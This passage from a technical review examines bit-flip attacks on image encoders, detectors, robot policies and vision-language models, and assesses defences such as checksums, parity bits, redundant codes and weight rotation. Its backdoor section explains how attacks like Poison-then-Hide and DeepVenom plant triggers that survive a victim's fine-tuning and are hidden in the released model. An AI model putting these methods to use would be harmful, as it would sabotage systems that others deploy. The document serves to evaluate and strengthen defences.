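| YOLOv8-seg | Box AP | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv8-seg | Mask AP | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

YOLOv8-seg loses 83.7% of its box AP after one flip and 86.3% after two. Its mask AP falls by 77.8% after one flip and 80.5% after two, but it was only 0.05 before any flips. Ultralytics lists about 0.30 for the smallest version of this model, so the mask scoring was probably faulty and the box result is better evidence.

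AP also doesn't separate errors in locating objects from errors in classifying them. In an example from Galil and colleagues, Mask R-CNN still outlines a dog well after one flip but assigns it to the wrong class. AP counts this as a missed dog and a false alarm, just as it would if the outline were wrong. In the same picture, the corrupted YOLOv8-seg misses the dog and detects a bird on its tail. One picture per detector cannot show how common either failure is. Scoring the same predictions again while ignoring class labels would show how much of the ability to locate objects remains.

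These tests used only DNL, with one and two flips, and Galil and colleagues describe no random-flip control. The results show that encoder damage can ruin a detector, but not how much the choice of weight mattered, because a random sign flip in the same early layers might also have done harm.

### Whether the detectors kept the public weights

If a detector was trained with its early layers frozen, those layers are still identical to the ones in the ImageNet classifier it started from. DNL would then choose the same weight in both models, so the COCO experiment would test whether the weight's coordinates transfer, as well as rerunning the attack on a detector.

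Galil and colleagues do not say whether the layers were frozen, but in the ResNet-50 detector they very probably were. The model comes from the torchvision library, whose Mask R-CNN code by default freezes the first convolution, the first group of blocks and all the encoder's batch normalisation. The library lists a box AP of 37.9% for its original ResNet-50 version. That fits the reported loss of 97.36%, which is the relative drop from 37.9% to 1%.

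The frozen part contains eleven convolutions, and DNL chooses from the first ten, so every convolution weight it could have flipped in this detector should have the same value as in the original ImageNet file. The comparison still lacks the effect of the same flip on the classifier. The main ImageNet results include a ResNet-50 that lost only about 7% to its first flip, but that model starts at 80.4% accuracy and so is a different, better-trained copy.

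ResNet-101 may offer a closer match. The ImageNet classifier in Galil and colleagues' tables has 77.4% accuracy, the figure torchvision lists for its original ResNet-101 weights. The first DNL flip cut that accuracy by 13.6% in relative terms, while the Mask R-CNN detector with a ResNet-101 encoder lost 97.5% of its box AP. If the two models share their early layers, changing the same weight did about seven times as much relative damage in detection. But torchvision does not publish a trained Mask R-CNN with this encoder, so it isn't clear where the detector came from or which layers were frozen during its training. Comparing the first ten convolutions in the two model files could settle whether the early layers match.

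Detection might be the more sensitive task because Mask R-CNN takes features from four depths of the encoder, including the output of the first group of blocks. An early error therefore reaches the head directly as well as through the later layers. The head also has to reject hundreds of background regions in each image, and a general shift in its scores can hide the real objects among many false detections.

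YOLOv8-seg is more likely to be a plain rerun, because Ultralytics' training code freezes no layers by default.

### Robot policies

Gao and colleagues reran a gradient search on robot-control models, storing the weights as 8-bit integers and leaving the image encoder intact. They also compared heads and found that the number of bit flips needed differed by a factor of about a hundred.

One of the models, OpenVLA, outputs each movement as one of 256 numbered steps, much as a language model outputs its next word. The table gives its results on four groups of simulated tasks.

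| Task group | Clean success | Flips needed for 0% success | Attacked trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 88.0% | 3 | 50 |
| Object | 80.0% | 5 | 30 |
| Goal | 83.3% | 2 | 30 |
| Long | 50.0% | 1 | 30 |

On the spatial tasks, 300 random flips left success at 80%. A variant of OpenVLA that outputs the movement directly as numbers failed after one flip in its head.

Two other models, π0 and π0.5, use flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. π0 needed about 100 flips and π0.5 about 300. Gao and colleagues suggest that the repeated refinement may weaken a disturbance, but they say their experiments don't establish this as the cause.

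The number of flips needed also depends heavily on what the search maximises. When Gao and colleagues maximised the overall size of π0's movements, the attack needed about 1,000 flips, compared with about 100 when they pushed the movements in one fixed direction. When they maximised the squared distance between the corrupted and clean movements, the attack failed, and π0 still succeeded in 76.7% of trials after 1,000 flips.

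That last failure occurs because the gradient is zero at the start of the search. If a is the corrupted output and a₀ the clean one, the slope of (a − a₀)² with respect to a is 2(a − a₀). The two outputs are equal at the start, so the gradient is zero for every weight and can't be used to choose which bit to flip.

A tester who attacks an encoder without a head can have the same problem if they use the obvious objective, the squared distance between clean and corrupted features. The search would then have no basis for choosing its first flip, and the encoder would look robust. Measuring the features along a fixed random direction avoids this.

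Gao and colleagues call their test on a different OpenVLA checkpoint and a different simulated robot "cross-benchmark transfer". Three flips reduced success on one task from 20.8% to 0%, and ten flips reduced it on another from 58.3% to 0%. They describe attacking the new checkpoint and do not mention reusing flip positions from the old one, so this was probably another rerun of the attack with newly chosen positions.

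They attribute the failures partly to small errors that build up over about 200 steps. Three flips changed OpenVLA's movements by an average of 0.105 per step, which they call modest. But the uncorrupted model's movements average 0.169 in size, so the average change was about 62% of a normal movement. Buildup may still matter, since the group with the longest tasks failed after a single flip, but that group also had the lowest success rate before any flips.

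The researchers also tested π0.5 on a physical robot arm that had to put a block in a bowl, changing the model's weights in software. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with clean weights, 16 with 100 random changes, and none with 100 chosen changes. Of the chosen changes, 99 were in a single output matrix and 96 were top-bit flips, while the random ones covered all eight bit positions and many layers. The control shows that random faults do little harm, but it can't separate the effect of choosing individual weights from the effect of choosing the matrix and bit.

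For someone who reuses an image encoder, these results are a warning against carrying a flip count from one head to another.

### Reusing positions chosen on a public encoder

The earliest test of coordinate transfer on image encoders is in the single-bit survey by Hong and colleagues. Their "teacher" networks were VGG16 and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. To make "student" networks, they copied the teacher's first ten layers, froze them, and added a new classification layer. The students' two tasks were recognising traffic signs and recognising 102 kinds of flower. They then corrupted 1,000 weights sampled from each layer of the teacher and observed how the same changes affected the student.

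Every vulnerable weight in the teacher's frozen layers was also vulnerable in the student, as were more than half of those in retrained layers. But Hong and colleagues write that they updated only the new classification layer, which conflicts with their results for retrained layers, so it is unclear how much of each student changed.

The frozen result is convincing but unsurprising, because the survey concentrated on exponent bits. Flipping these bits causes huge values that will overwhelm almost any head, whatever its task. A sign flip does subtler damage, and a head that hardly uses the affected feature might still work.

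The figure for retrained layers is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the survey found over 40% of the weights in both networks vulnerable. Even if a student's retrained layers had nothing in common with the teacher's, roughly half of the teacher's vulnerable weights would be vulnerable in the student by coincidence. To show real transfer, a tester would also have to report what share of the teacher's harmless weights are vulnerable in the student. If that share is also about half, knowing which of the teacher's weights are vulnerable doesn't help an attacker.

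Hong and colleagues give another reason why frozen layers matter, besides the choice of bits to corrupt. Some systems save memory by keeping a single physical copy of identical pages used by different programs. An attacker who loads the public teacher model on the same machine could then share memory with the victim's product, and a fault in a shared page would affect both. The system merges only pages that match bit for bit, so fine-tuned or differently quantised layers are not exposed in this way. An operator can also turn merging off.

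#### Language models inside image-reading models

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* is the most direct recent test. It covers three public language models and nine vision-language models (VLMs) built on them, which answer questions about pictures. The researchers used five methods to choose bits in each language model and kept the top 64 from each method. They flipped each of these bits individually, first in the language model and then at the same position in the three matching VLMs, without searching again. They stored the attacked weights as 8-bit integers.

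The table shows how many of the 64 bits removed at least half of a model's accuracy. A range means the three VLMs differed.

| Method for choosing bits | Llama-2 | Its VLMs | Gemma-2 | Its VLMs | Mistral | Its VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| GDF | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
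| BFA | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |

The paper's summary reports accuracy drops of at least 50% in the VLMs, but most of the bits caused drops that large in only three of the fifteen combinations of method and language model: AttentionBreaker on Llama-2 and on Mistral, and BFA on Mistral. On the Gemma-2 family, only BFA found any such bits.

AttentionBreaker's bits appear far more harmful in the Llama-2 VLMs than in Llama-2 itself, as the number of bits that cross the 50% loss line rises from 1 to 64. Most of that rise comes from the scoring. The language models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. Llama-2 started at 47.1%, so falling to that level would be a relative loss of only 46.9%, and it could hardly cross the 50% line. The VLMs answered open questions, where a broken model scores close to 0%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a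 model predicts ordinary text, confirms that the bits had already badly damaged Llama-2. It rose from 8.4 to at least 1,000 for 61 of the 64 bits.

With BFA on Mistral, 44 bits are harmful in the language model and 33 to 46 are harmful in its VLMs, but these counts don't show whether the bits are largely the same or only partly so. A table listing each bit's effect in both the language model and the VLMs would show how much they overlap.

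The number format probably helps positions transfer. The researchers set the step size of each weight matrix to its largest weight divided by 127, so flipping the top bit, which is worth 128 steps, moves any weight by about the size of the largest one in its matrix. Training a VLM can change an individual weight substantially without changing the size of this jump. The effect of a floating-point sign flip depends more on how fine-tuning changed that weight.

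Of the 192 bits DNL chose in the three language models, 191 removed less than 10% of the accuracy when flipped alone. This is some of the first evidence on how DNL's ranking performs with actual 8-bit integers, and it agrees with the argument that weight size is a poor guide in that format. The evidence is limited because DNL normally flips several bits together and the test covered only the first five blocks of language models.

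All the flips were in the language part, so these results don't measure the effect of corrupting an image encoder. The three Llama-2 VLMs use different image encoders, based on CLIP, on SigLIP, and on SigLIP combined with a DINO model. For each of the five methods, all three models lost half their accuracy after the same number of bit flips. Once the language part is damaged, the choice of image encoder evidently makes little difference.

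#### A score for coordinate transfer

The loss in the second model is hard to interpret on its own. A loss of 60% may mean that the positions transferred well, or that almost any flip in those layers does the same. It helps to compare it with random flips and with a fresh search on the second model:

transfer ratio = (loss from reused flips − loss from random flips) / (loss from freshly chosen flips − loss from random flips)

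Suppose five flips chosen on the public encoder remove 60% of a fine-tuned model's accuracy, five random flips remove 1%, and five flips chosen on the fine-tuned model remove 85%. Subtracting the random loss from the other two gives a ratio of 59/84, or about 70%. An attacker who never sees the fine-tuned weights would then do about 70% of the extra damage that one who sees them could do. The ratio can exceed 100%, because a search on the fine-tuned model does not always find the best flips. It is useless when that search does hardly more harm than random flips, so a tester should also report the three losses.

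The way a product adapts its encoder determines what this test can show. With a frozen encoder in the original format, the reused and fresh flips are identical for a method like DNL, so the ratio is 100% by construction. The more interesting measurement is then how the damage differs between heads. LoRA, which trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, can behave the same way if the product keeps those matrices separate, because the encoder's stored bits still match the public file. Adding the matrices into the weights to save time changes those bits.

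### Changes that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little. With a common optimiser such as Adam, one training step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so 5,000 steps at a rate of 0.00001 can move it by about 0.05. If a sign flip turned 0.5 into −0.5 before fine-tuning, the weight would end between −0.55 and −0.45, so the flipped bit itself is likely to survive.

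Even if the flipped weight survives training, the harm may not, because other weights can adjust to compensate. If the flip ruins accuracy on ordinary images, the training loss starts high and every step works to reduce it. The owner would also notice that training was going badly. Clean training images don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the network's response to it. This is probably why research on survival studies backdoors, measured by attack success rate (ASR), rather than lost accuracy.

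#### A few flips during fine-tuning

*WBP* (2024), short for weight bit poisoning, assumes that the victim downloads a clean public model and that the attacker flips bits in memory while the victim fine-tunes it. The attacker chooses the bits in advance using the public model, without knowing the downstream task, and looks for flips that push the features of images with the trigger far away from those of ordinary images. Any head the victim then trains has to assign that distant group of features to some class. *WBP* reports high success rates for convolutional networks and vision transformers on several image classification tasks.

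*DeepVenom* (2024) attacks at the same moment but chooses the flips on several copies of the model that the attacker fine-tunes locally, because bits that work in all the copies should also work in the victim's version. The attack repeats this process over several rounds to stabilise the backdoor as training continues. It needed 11 to 49 flips on convolutional and transformer models and reached a mean ASR of 97.8%. The attack flipped bits in real DDR3 and DDR4 memory, which makes this stronger physical evidence than most work on encoders.

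Both attacks test two things at once, because the attacker picks bit positions on one copy of the model and the flips must survive training on another. To separate transfer from survival, a tester can flip the same bits after fine-tuning and compare the success rates. Interpreting the ASR also requires the usual trigger-only control, in this case a model fine-tuned without any flips.

#### Hiding a backdoor in the whole encoder

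*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a tampered encoder and has no access to the victim's training. The attacker retrains the encoder and can change every weight, so this is not targeted corruption of a few chosen bits. But it shows how far a hidden change can carry when there is no limit on how many weights the attacker changes.

The attacker first gathers a small set of images similar to those the victim is likely to use. They fine-tune several copies of the encoder on these images and design a faint trigger that is harmless in the original but effective in all the copies. Next they train the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together. Finally they suppress the backdoor with the penalty

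max(0, 2 + z_target − largest other score)

where z_target is the score of the attacker's class on an image with the trigger. The penalty reaches zero only when some other class scores at least 2 points higher. The published encoder then appears to ignore the trigger, and the victim's own clean fine-tuning brings the response back.

With ResNet-50 and RESISC, a set of aerial photographs in 45 classes, the ASR was 0.01% before fine-tuning and 87.05% after it. The low ASR at release is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, because the hidden model could not yet do the task that the trigger is meant to disrupt. It classified only 2.09% of RESISC images correctly, about the one in 45 expected from guessing.

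Jin and colleagues also tested two cases where the victim's images came from a different source than the attacker's. In one, the attacker used RESISC and the victim fine-tuned on UC Merced, another set of aerial photographs, with "parking lot" as the target class in both. In the other, the task was to find tumours in tissue images from Camelyon17, and the test images came from a hospital that the victim's training data did not include. Beside the ASR, they report a stricter score called Flip-ASR, which counts only images from other classes that the trigger moves into the target class.

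| Encoder | Victim's test images | Clean accuracy | ASR | Flip-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Camelyon17, new hospital | 87.95% | 91.94% | 71.81% |
| DINOv2 | Camelyon17, new hospital | 99.32% | 71.54% | 40.47% |
| ResNet-50 | UC Merced | 89.00% | 94.11% | 87.46% |
| CLIP | UC Merced | 92.27% | 61.04% | 48.91% |
| DINOv2 | UC Merced | 91.34% | 55.78% | 39.74% |

Flip-ASR, the stricter score, matters most on Camelyon17, which has only two classes. If about half the images already belong to the target class and are still assigned to it after the attack, a Flip-ASR of 40.47% produces an ordinary ASR of about 70%, close to the 71.54% reported. Most of that ASR therefore comes from images that were already in the target class.

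The backdoor was weaker in CLIP and DINOv2 than in ResNet-50, but it carried over to new data in all three. CLIP's Flip-ASR on UC Merced varied widely across the five runs, with a 95% interval of ±17 points.

The damage carried over much less well when the images looked different. Flip-ASR was 45.22% on house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN). When Jin and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on MNIST, which has the same ten digits in neat handwriting, Flip-ASR fell to 1.07%. When the victim fine-tuned on MNIST, it fell to 0.04%, while clean accuracy reached 99.39%. Sharing the same classes was not enough for the damage to carry over, and Jin and colleagues say they do not claim transfer to unrelated tasks.

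Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how much of the encoder the victim trains. Jin and colleagues cite an older attack, Latent Backdoor, whose ASR drops from 99% to 0% when the victim fine-tunes every layer instead of keeping some frozen. Poison-then-Hide was designed for full fine-tuning, but it still had an ASR of 54.98% in one LoRA run that trained only 2.54% of the parameters. One run on a small ResNet-18 is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that training so few parameters removes a backdoor.

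These results seem to conflict with the claim in *WBP* that one list of flips works for any downstream task. Part of the difference is that Poison-then-Hide must make the model assign images with the trigger to a class chosen in advance, while a task-independent attack can use whichever class the new head assigns. The timing also differs, because WBP's faults happen during the victim's training.

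But Jin and colleagues also tested NeuBA, an older task-independent attack that likewise gives images with the trigger unusual features. Its trigger had almost no effect after full fine-tuning. ResNet-50 fine-tuned on UC Merced misclassified 12.71% of images with the trigger and 12.30% of clean images. On Camelyon17, the two error rates were 15.66% and 15.61%. WBP's flips might last longer, but a tester should check them after full fine-tuning with long training and report the ordinary error rate beside the result.

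### What nobody has tested on image encoders

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that involved choosing a few damaging bits on a current encoder such as DINOv3 or SigLIP and flipping the same positions in models fine-tuned from it. The nearest results involve exponent bits in VGG16 and ResNet-50, the language half of VLMs, or detectors whose early layers were probably frozen. It is also unknown how well positions chosen in one number format work in another, for example when the public file is 32-bit and the product is 8-bit. Flipping the top bit has a different effect in each format, so a position chosen in the 32-bit file may be a poor choice in the 8-bit product.

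The backdoor studies show that small weight changes can last through training, but they don't show whether a flip that lowers ordinary accuracy stays harmful after fine-tuning. A tester could flip three to five signs in a pretrained encoder, fine-tune it normally, and compare the result with an identical run from the clean file. If the two end at the same accuracy, fine-tuning has repaired the damage. The tester could then restore the original signs in the fine-tuned encoder. If accuracy falls, the network has come to depend on the corrupted values, and "repairing" the encoder from a trusted copy of the public file would do harm.

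One experiment could answer many of the open questions about coordinate transfer. The tester would take a single public encoder and save one list of flips and one matched random list. They would apply both lists to frozen copies with heads for fine-grained classification, detection and segmentation, and then to copies fine-tuned at several learning rates. Plotting the transfer ratio against how far the weights moved would show how much fine-tuning it takes before an attacker's knowledge of the public file stops being useful. The frozen copies would show whether one flip does several times more damage to a detector than to a classifier, as the ResNet-101 figures suggest.

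## Protecting the weights and testing the protection

A defender can detect changed weights and reload the originals, store important bits more than once, or alter the network so that flipping any single bit has little effect. Several of these options use almost no extra memory. However, researchers have tested many of them only against random faults, or have not said whether the attacker knew about the protection.

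### Checksums and reloading

A checksum is a short number computed from a block of weights. The system stores it while the weights are clean, computes it again later and compares the two. If they differ, the system can reload the block from a trusted copy, which fully restores accuracy. The main drawback is time. At a reading speed of 100 GB per second, scanning the 343 MB of a 32-bit ViT-B takes about 3.4 milliseconds, and a bit flip just after a scan affects every output until the next one.

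Checksums for neural networks can be very small. Velčický and colleagues cite a detection rate of 96.1% for RADAR, which stores two bits per group of weights and needs 5.6 KB for ResNet-18. They cite 100% for HASHTAG, which compares hashes and needs 1.8 KB.

RADAR sets all the weights in a damaged group to zero rather than reloading them. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested it on four language models with 8-bit weights, flipping 0.03% of the bits at random. All four models failed in every one of 1,000 trials. Each group of 512 weights has 4,096 bits, so it received 1.2 flips on average. About 71% of the groups had at least one flip, and zeroing that much of a network destroys it. Few attackers could cause so many flips, but the result is a good reason to reload damaged weights instead of zeroing them.

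A two-bit checksum is also weak against an attacker who knows how it works. In three language models, Liu and Chen found single flips that ruined the unprotected model. With RADAR in place, two flips in the same group did the same damage without changing the checksum. A cryptographic hash removes this weakness if the attacker cannot change the stored hash or switch off the check.

### Using spare bits inside each weight

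The lowest bits of a 32-bit weight hardly affect accuracy, so a defender can use them for error checking without using extra memory. Baradaran and colleagues use the lowest bit for parity. If a weight's 32 bits contain an odd number of 1s, they invert the lowest bit to make the number even. If a bit later flips, the number becomes odd, and the system sets the weight to zero.

Baradaran and colleagues tested parity protection on nine vision transformers with CIFAR-10. The protected models stayed reliable up to an error rate of about one bit in 100,000, which they describe as an improvement of up to three orders of magnitude. For DeiT-tiny the improvement was closer to two orders, since the spread of results at 2 errors in 100,000 bits with parity resembled the spread at 2 in 10 million without it.

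Parity should help less against sign flips chosen by an attacker. If the attacker flips the sign of a weight of 0.5, the system sets it to 0 instead of leaving it at −0.5. By the second-order estimate behind DNL, zeroing the weight still does a quarter of the damage that the flip would. Baradaran and colleagues justify zeroing because most weights are close to zero, but DNL picks the largest ones. Parity also misses any even number of flips in one weight, so an attacker could hide a sign flip by flipping a second bit in the same weight. The experiments flipped one bit at a time in randomly chosen weights, so they hardly tested this kind of attack.

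Ahmadilivani and colleagues protect only the top exponent bit. Their method, MSET, stores two copies of it in the two lowest mantissa bits and takes a majority vote, which repairs a single error without deleting the weight. On two small ImageNet transformers, MSET worked up to an error rate of 3 in 100,000, about 5,500 flips in a 32-bit model, outperforming hardware ECC alone. MSET and ECC together withstood up to 20,000 flips, including flips in the ECC check bits.

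MSET leaves the sign bit unprotected, so it does nothing against DNL. A designer could copy the sign into two more mantissa bits, for a total of four. Overwriting four mantissa bits would change a 32-bit weight by less than 0.0002%, but it could change a float16 weight by up to 1.5%, which might affect accuracy. Ahmadilivani and colleagues did not test this variant.

### Longer codes and binary weights

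Redundant encodings such as DeepNcode make each weight harder for an attacker to change. They need no retraining and leave the clean accuracy unchanged, but they take up much more space. Velčický and colleagues store each 8-bit weight in 12 to 14 bits, which increases storage by 50% to 75%, and each 4-bit weight in 7 to 9 bits, which increases it by 75% to 125%.

For 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the 12-bit code raised the average number of flips BFA needed from 19 to 223. The second figure is the average number of flips it would take to make the same weight changes in the code that BFA had made in the unprotected model. BFA was not run on the encoded model.

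An attacker who knows the code would choose different changes. In the 7-bit code for 4-bit weights, changing 5 to −3 takes seven flips, but changing 5 to −8 takes only three and moves the weight further. Every changed weight requires at least three flips, and measuring how much more protection the code gives in practice would require a new search on the encoded model. Galil and colleagues report that sign flips also worked against a similar encoding defence and a defence that rescales the stored weights, but they give no accuracy figures for either.

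Binary networks restrict most weights to two values, usually +1 and −1. Velčický and colleagues cite a claim that one such design, RA-BNN, makes a network 125 times more resistant to the bit-flip attack (BFA). RA-BNN requires retraining the whole network, and the robust version is four times the size of the unprotected one.

Galil and colleagues used the RA-BNN recipe to train a binary ResNet-18 and attacked it with DNL. The first flip removed 0.1% of its accuracy, three flips removed 60.7% and ten removed 96.5%. The ordinary ResNet-18 in their ImageNet tests lost 27.1% after three flips and 70.6% after ten, so the binary network did worse from the third flip on. The comparison is rough because they do not say which dataset they used for the binary network.

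It is also unclear what DNL ranked, since weights that are all +1 or −1 have the same size. The attack may have used the higher-precision values that binary networks keep during training, or it may have hit layers that the recipe does not make binary. In that case, protecting those layers separately might restore much of the resistance.

### Spreading out the sensitivity

Liu and Chen traced three ruinous single-bit faults in language models to unusually strong activation channels. An activation channel is one position in the list of numbers that enters a layer. A wrong weight causes an error equal to the change in the weight times its input, so errors on a strong channel are large. In two of the models, the fault was on the strongest of several thousand channels in its layer.

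Their defence, Rotated Robustness, mixes the strong channels with the others. If X holds a layer's inputs and W its weights, then for any orthogonal matrix Q (one that preserves the length of every vector)

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The defender stores QᵀW instead of W and applies Q to the inputs as the model runs. The output stays the same apart from rounding error when the new weights are quantised.

Suppose one channel has the value 8 and the other 1,023 are zero. Full mixing leaves a value of 8/√1,024, or 0.25, in every channel. Before mixing, a flip that changes a weight by 1 changes the output by 8 if the weight is on the strong channel, and has no effect otherwise. After mixing, the same flip changes the output by 0.25 on any channel. The average squared error over all positions stays the same, because 8² equals 1,024 × 0.25². Mixing therefore helps mainly against an attacker looking for the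 worst position, and against rare random flips that land there.

Liu and Chen count a model as failed when its perplexity exceeds 100. Without protection, all eight models failed after 2 to 18 flips chosen by a gradient search. With the rotation, the weakest model lasted 79 flips and six lasted all 100. QuaRot, a simpler rotation designed for quantisation, did about as well on five of the eight models, so much of the benefit may come from mixing in general.

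Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the rotation and wants to recreate a particular fault from the unprotected model. This took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips. Liu and Chen acknowledge that these numbers do not measure the fewest flips an attack could need. The model that needed 1,906 flips in this test failed after 79 in the gradient search, although the search only had to reach a milder level of damage.

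No protected model failed in 1,000 random-fault trials, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Without protection, three of the four models failed in only 0.1% or 0.2% of trials, so the benefit is clear only for Qwen2.5-7B, whose observed failure rate fell from 3.4% to zero.

Vision transformers use the same kind of matrix multiplication as text models, so the method could in principle protect an image encoder. Liu and Chen tested only text models with 8-bit weights and say that images may activate different channels. The rotation does not cover normalisation weights, and their tests did not include the quantisation scale factors.

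### Comparing the costs

| Protection | Extra memory | Extra time | Clean accuracy | Test behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit checksums (RADAR) | 0.05% | 2–5% on a whole input, up to 131% when generating text piece by piece | Unchanged | Informed attacker, language models |
| Parity in the lowest bit | None | 31 simple operations per weight and check | Almost unchanged | Random flips, vision transformers |
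| Copies of the top exponent bit (MSET) | None | Described as small | Almost unchanged | Random flips, vision transformers |
| Longer codes (DeepNcode) | 50–125% | Described as negligible | Unchanged | Converted flip counts, small convolutional networks |
| Binary weights (RA-BNN) | About four times the model size | Full retraining | Can fall | DNL on ResNet-18 |
| Rotation | 0.1–0.6% | 5–14% on a whole input | Almost unchanged | Gradient search, language models |

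An image encoder processes all its patches together, so the times for a whole input are the better guide, though they depend heavily on hardware and software. The RADAR paper claimed less than 1% extra computation on a different system, while Liu and Chen measured up to 131% on a data-centre GPU.

Checking the calculations as well as the stored weights takes more memory and computation. Baradaran and colleagues compare their parity check with ALBERTA, which adds checksums to a transformer's matrix multiplications. ALBERTA needs 25% more memory and about 125 billion multiplications on a ViT-Base. The parity check needs 2.7 billion operations, each of which takes much less computation than a multiplication.

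### Protecting only the weights that matter most

Selective protection uses extra storage to guard a small share of the weights. Galil and colleagues propose choosing these weights by DNL score and protecting their sign bits with copies or an error-correcting code. To test whether DNL picks the right weights, they protected the highest-scoring ones and attacked the models with BFA, allowing up to ten bit flips. The table gives the accuracy reduction in per cent.

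| Model | No protection | About 0.001% protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87 | 58.83 (100 weights) | 0.00 (100,000) |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87 | 39.08 (250 weights) | 1.30 (250,000) |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.90 | 99.80 (30 weights) | 44.30 (30,000) |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30 | 40.51 (900 weights) | 0.21 (900,000) |

Protecting 250 of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights cut the damage by more than half, a large effect for so little storage. However, Galil and colleagues summarise these results too favourably. They write that protecting 0.001% of the weights halves the damage to both ResNets, but the damage to ResNet-18 fell by only a third. They also write that protecting 1% stops the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.30% of its accuracy. Protecting 0.001% made almost no difference to MobileNet-V2.

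The heading of their table describes the scores as losses after ten flips, but the text suggests they are averages over budgets of one to ten flips. If they are averages, ResNet-50's score of 1.30% could reflect a 13% loss at ten flips and no loss at smaller budgets.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the attacker knew which weights were protected. Galil and colleagues don't say whether they reran BFA on the unprotected weights or only cancelled the flips that hit protected ones. If flipping any one of ten weights would ruin a model and the defender protects the first five that the search finds, cancelling the original flips makes the defence look perfect. But a new search would find one of the other five, and flipping it would do just as much damage. Yao and colleagues saw a similar result on VGG-16 when they blocked the bits their search had chosen.

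DNL normally ranks weights in the first ten layers, but in ResNet-50 the convolutions in those layers hold only about 206,000 weights, and the defence protected 250,000. It must therefore have included weights from later layers. Anyone reproducing the defence has to decide how many layers to rank and whether to protect every bit of each chosen weight or only the sign bit.

#### The test with 100,000 random flips

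Galil and colleagues also tested selective protection on the sixteen networks that 100,000 random sign flips had badly damaged. They protected between 1% and 20% of the sign bits, starting with those of the largest weights, and report that even modest coverage greatly reduced the damage. As a control, they protected the same shares of randomly chosen sign bits, which barely helped even at 20%. The results appear in plots, without exact figures.

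The control's result was almost certain in advance. Protecting a random 20% of the signs stops about 20,000 of the 100,000 flips. In the rough formula for random sign flips, a layer's typical error grows with the square root of the number of flips, so this protection reduces the error by only about 11%. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, the largest 20% account for about 65% of the sum of squared weights, and protecting those instead reduces the typical error by about 41%.

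For the largest 1%, the same calculation predicts a cut of only about 4%. If protecting 1% of the weights really helped a great deal, a few weights must matter far more than a bell curve implies, which would support choosing weights by size.

Galil and colleagues used random flips so that the test would not depend on their own scoring method. They argue that the protection should therefore hold against attackers who use other scores. Random flips are too weak a test to support that claim. In ResNet-50, 100,000 flips change 0.4% of the weights, so a single dangerous weight left unprotected would go unflipped in more than 99% of runs. In SqueezeNet 1.1, one of the smallest networks, the same number of flips would still miss it in about 92% of runs.

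#### How much memory it takes

Take an encoder with 25 million weights in 32-bit format, which fills 100 MB. Protecting 1% of its signs means protecting 250,000 bits.

| What the system stores | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra copies of each chosen sign | 250,000 × 2 bits | 62.5 KB |
| A code for the chosen signs, in place of copies | 8 check bits per 64 signs | 3.9 KB |
| A list of the chosen positions | 250,000 × 25 bits | 781 KB |
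| Two extra copies of every sign, with no list | 25 million × 2 bits | 6.25 MB |
| SECDED for the whole encoder | 12.5% of 100 MB | 12.5 MB |

The two copies and the list together add about 0.84% to storage. Most of that is the list, because each position among 25 million weights takes 25 bits. The list is also a new target for attack, since a wrong position would make the system overwrite a correct weight.

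Protecting every weight takes only 12.5 MB here, so protecting only selected weights helps little unless the device is very short of memory. It saves more in large models. Gao and colleagues estimate that parity for a robot-control model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take about 0.9 GB.

Storing copies of the weights' sign bits in the same memory gives limited protection against an attacker who can find them. With three copies and a majority vote, an attacker must flip two bits instead of one to change a sign. The 1P-DNL attack can ruin ResNet-50 by changing one sign, so two flips would still be enough. Copies help more if they are stored where the attacker cannot write, or if any disagreement between them triggers a reload from a trusted file.

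### What a sound test needs

Gao and colleagues give a good example of how to test protection, although they worked on robot policies rather than image encoders. They removed the protected weights from the attacker's list of candidates and ran the attack again on the rest. In a model that outputs movements directly, protecting the output layers (2.3% of the weights) was useless because the new search found three bit flips in an early layer that still broke the model. When that layer was also protected, for a total of 5.3% of the weights, the attack needed 100 flips.

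In simulated tasks without protection, three chosen flips reduced the robot's success rate from 90% to zero. Protecting only the early layer, which contains 3.1% of the weights, kept the success rate at 80% after three flips and 60% after 100. When a random 3.0% of the weights were protected instead, the robot succeeded in 10% of trials, so the choice of layer mattered.

The protection did not carry over to π0, which produces movements by a different method. Protecting 14% of the part that generates its movements failed because the attack could target other weights. A list of critical weights made with one head may therefore not work with another.

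For an image encoder, a test that could support a claim of protection would include the following:

- **An informed attacker.** The attacker knows the method and which bits it protects, and searches again after the protection is in place. Any bits the defence adds count towards the flip budget.
- **Several search methods.** BFA, DNL and 1P-DNL can rank the same models differently, so the tester runs all three, adds exponent flips for floating-point weights, and reports the greatest loss at each budget.
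- **Everything in memory.** The attacker can also change scale factors, normalisation weights, checksums, copies and position lists, unless the system keeps them somewhere safer.
- **Random faults.** Runs at several error rates cover all the stored bits, including those the defence adds, and the results show the spread as well as the mean.
- **A random-protection control.** The tester protects the same number of randomly chosen bits in the same layers. If that works as well, the scoring method adds nothing.
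- **Every downstream head.** The test covers each classifier, detector and segmentation model that uses the encoder. Fine-tuned copies need new checksums and a new ranking, because their weights have changed.
- **Triggered images.** For a defence meant to stop backdoors, the tester also measures the attack success rate.
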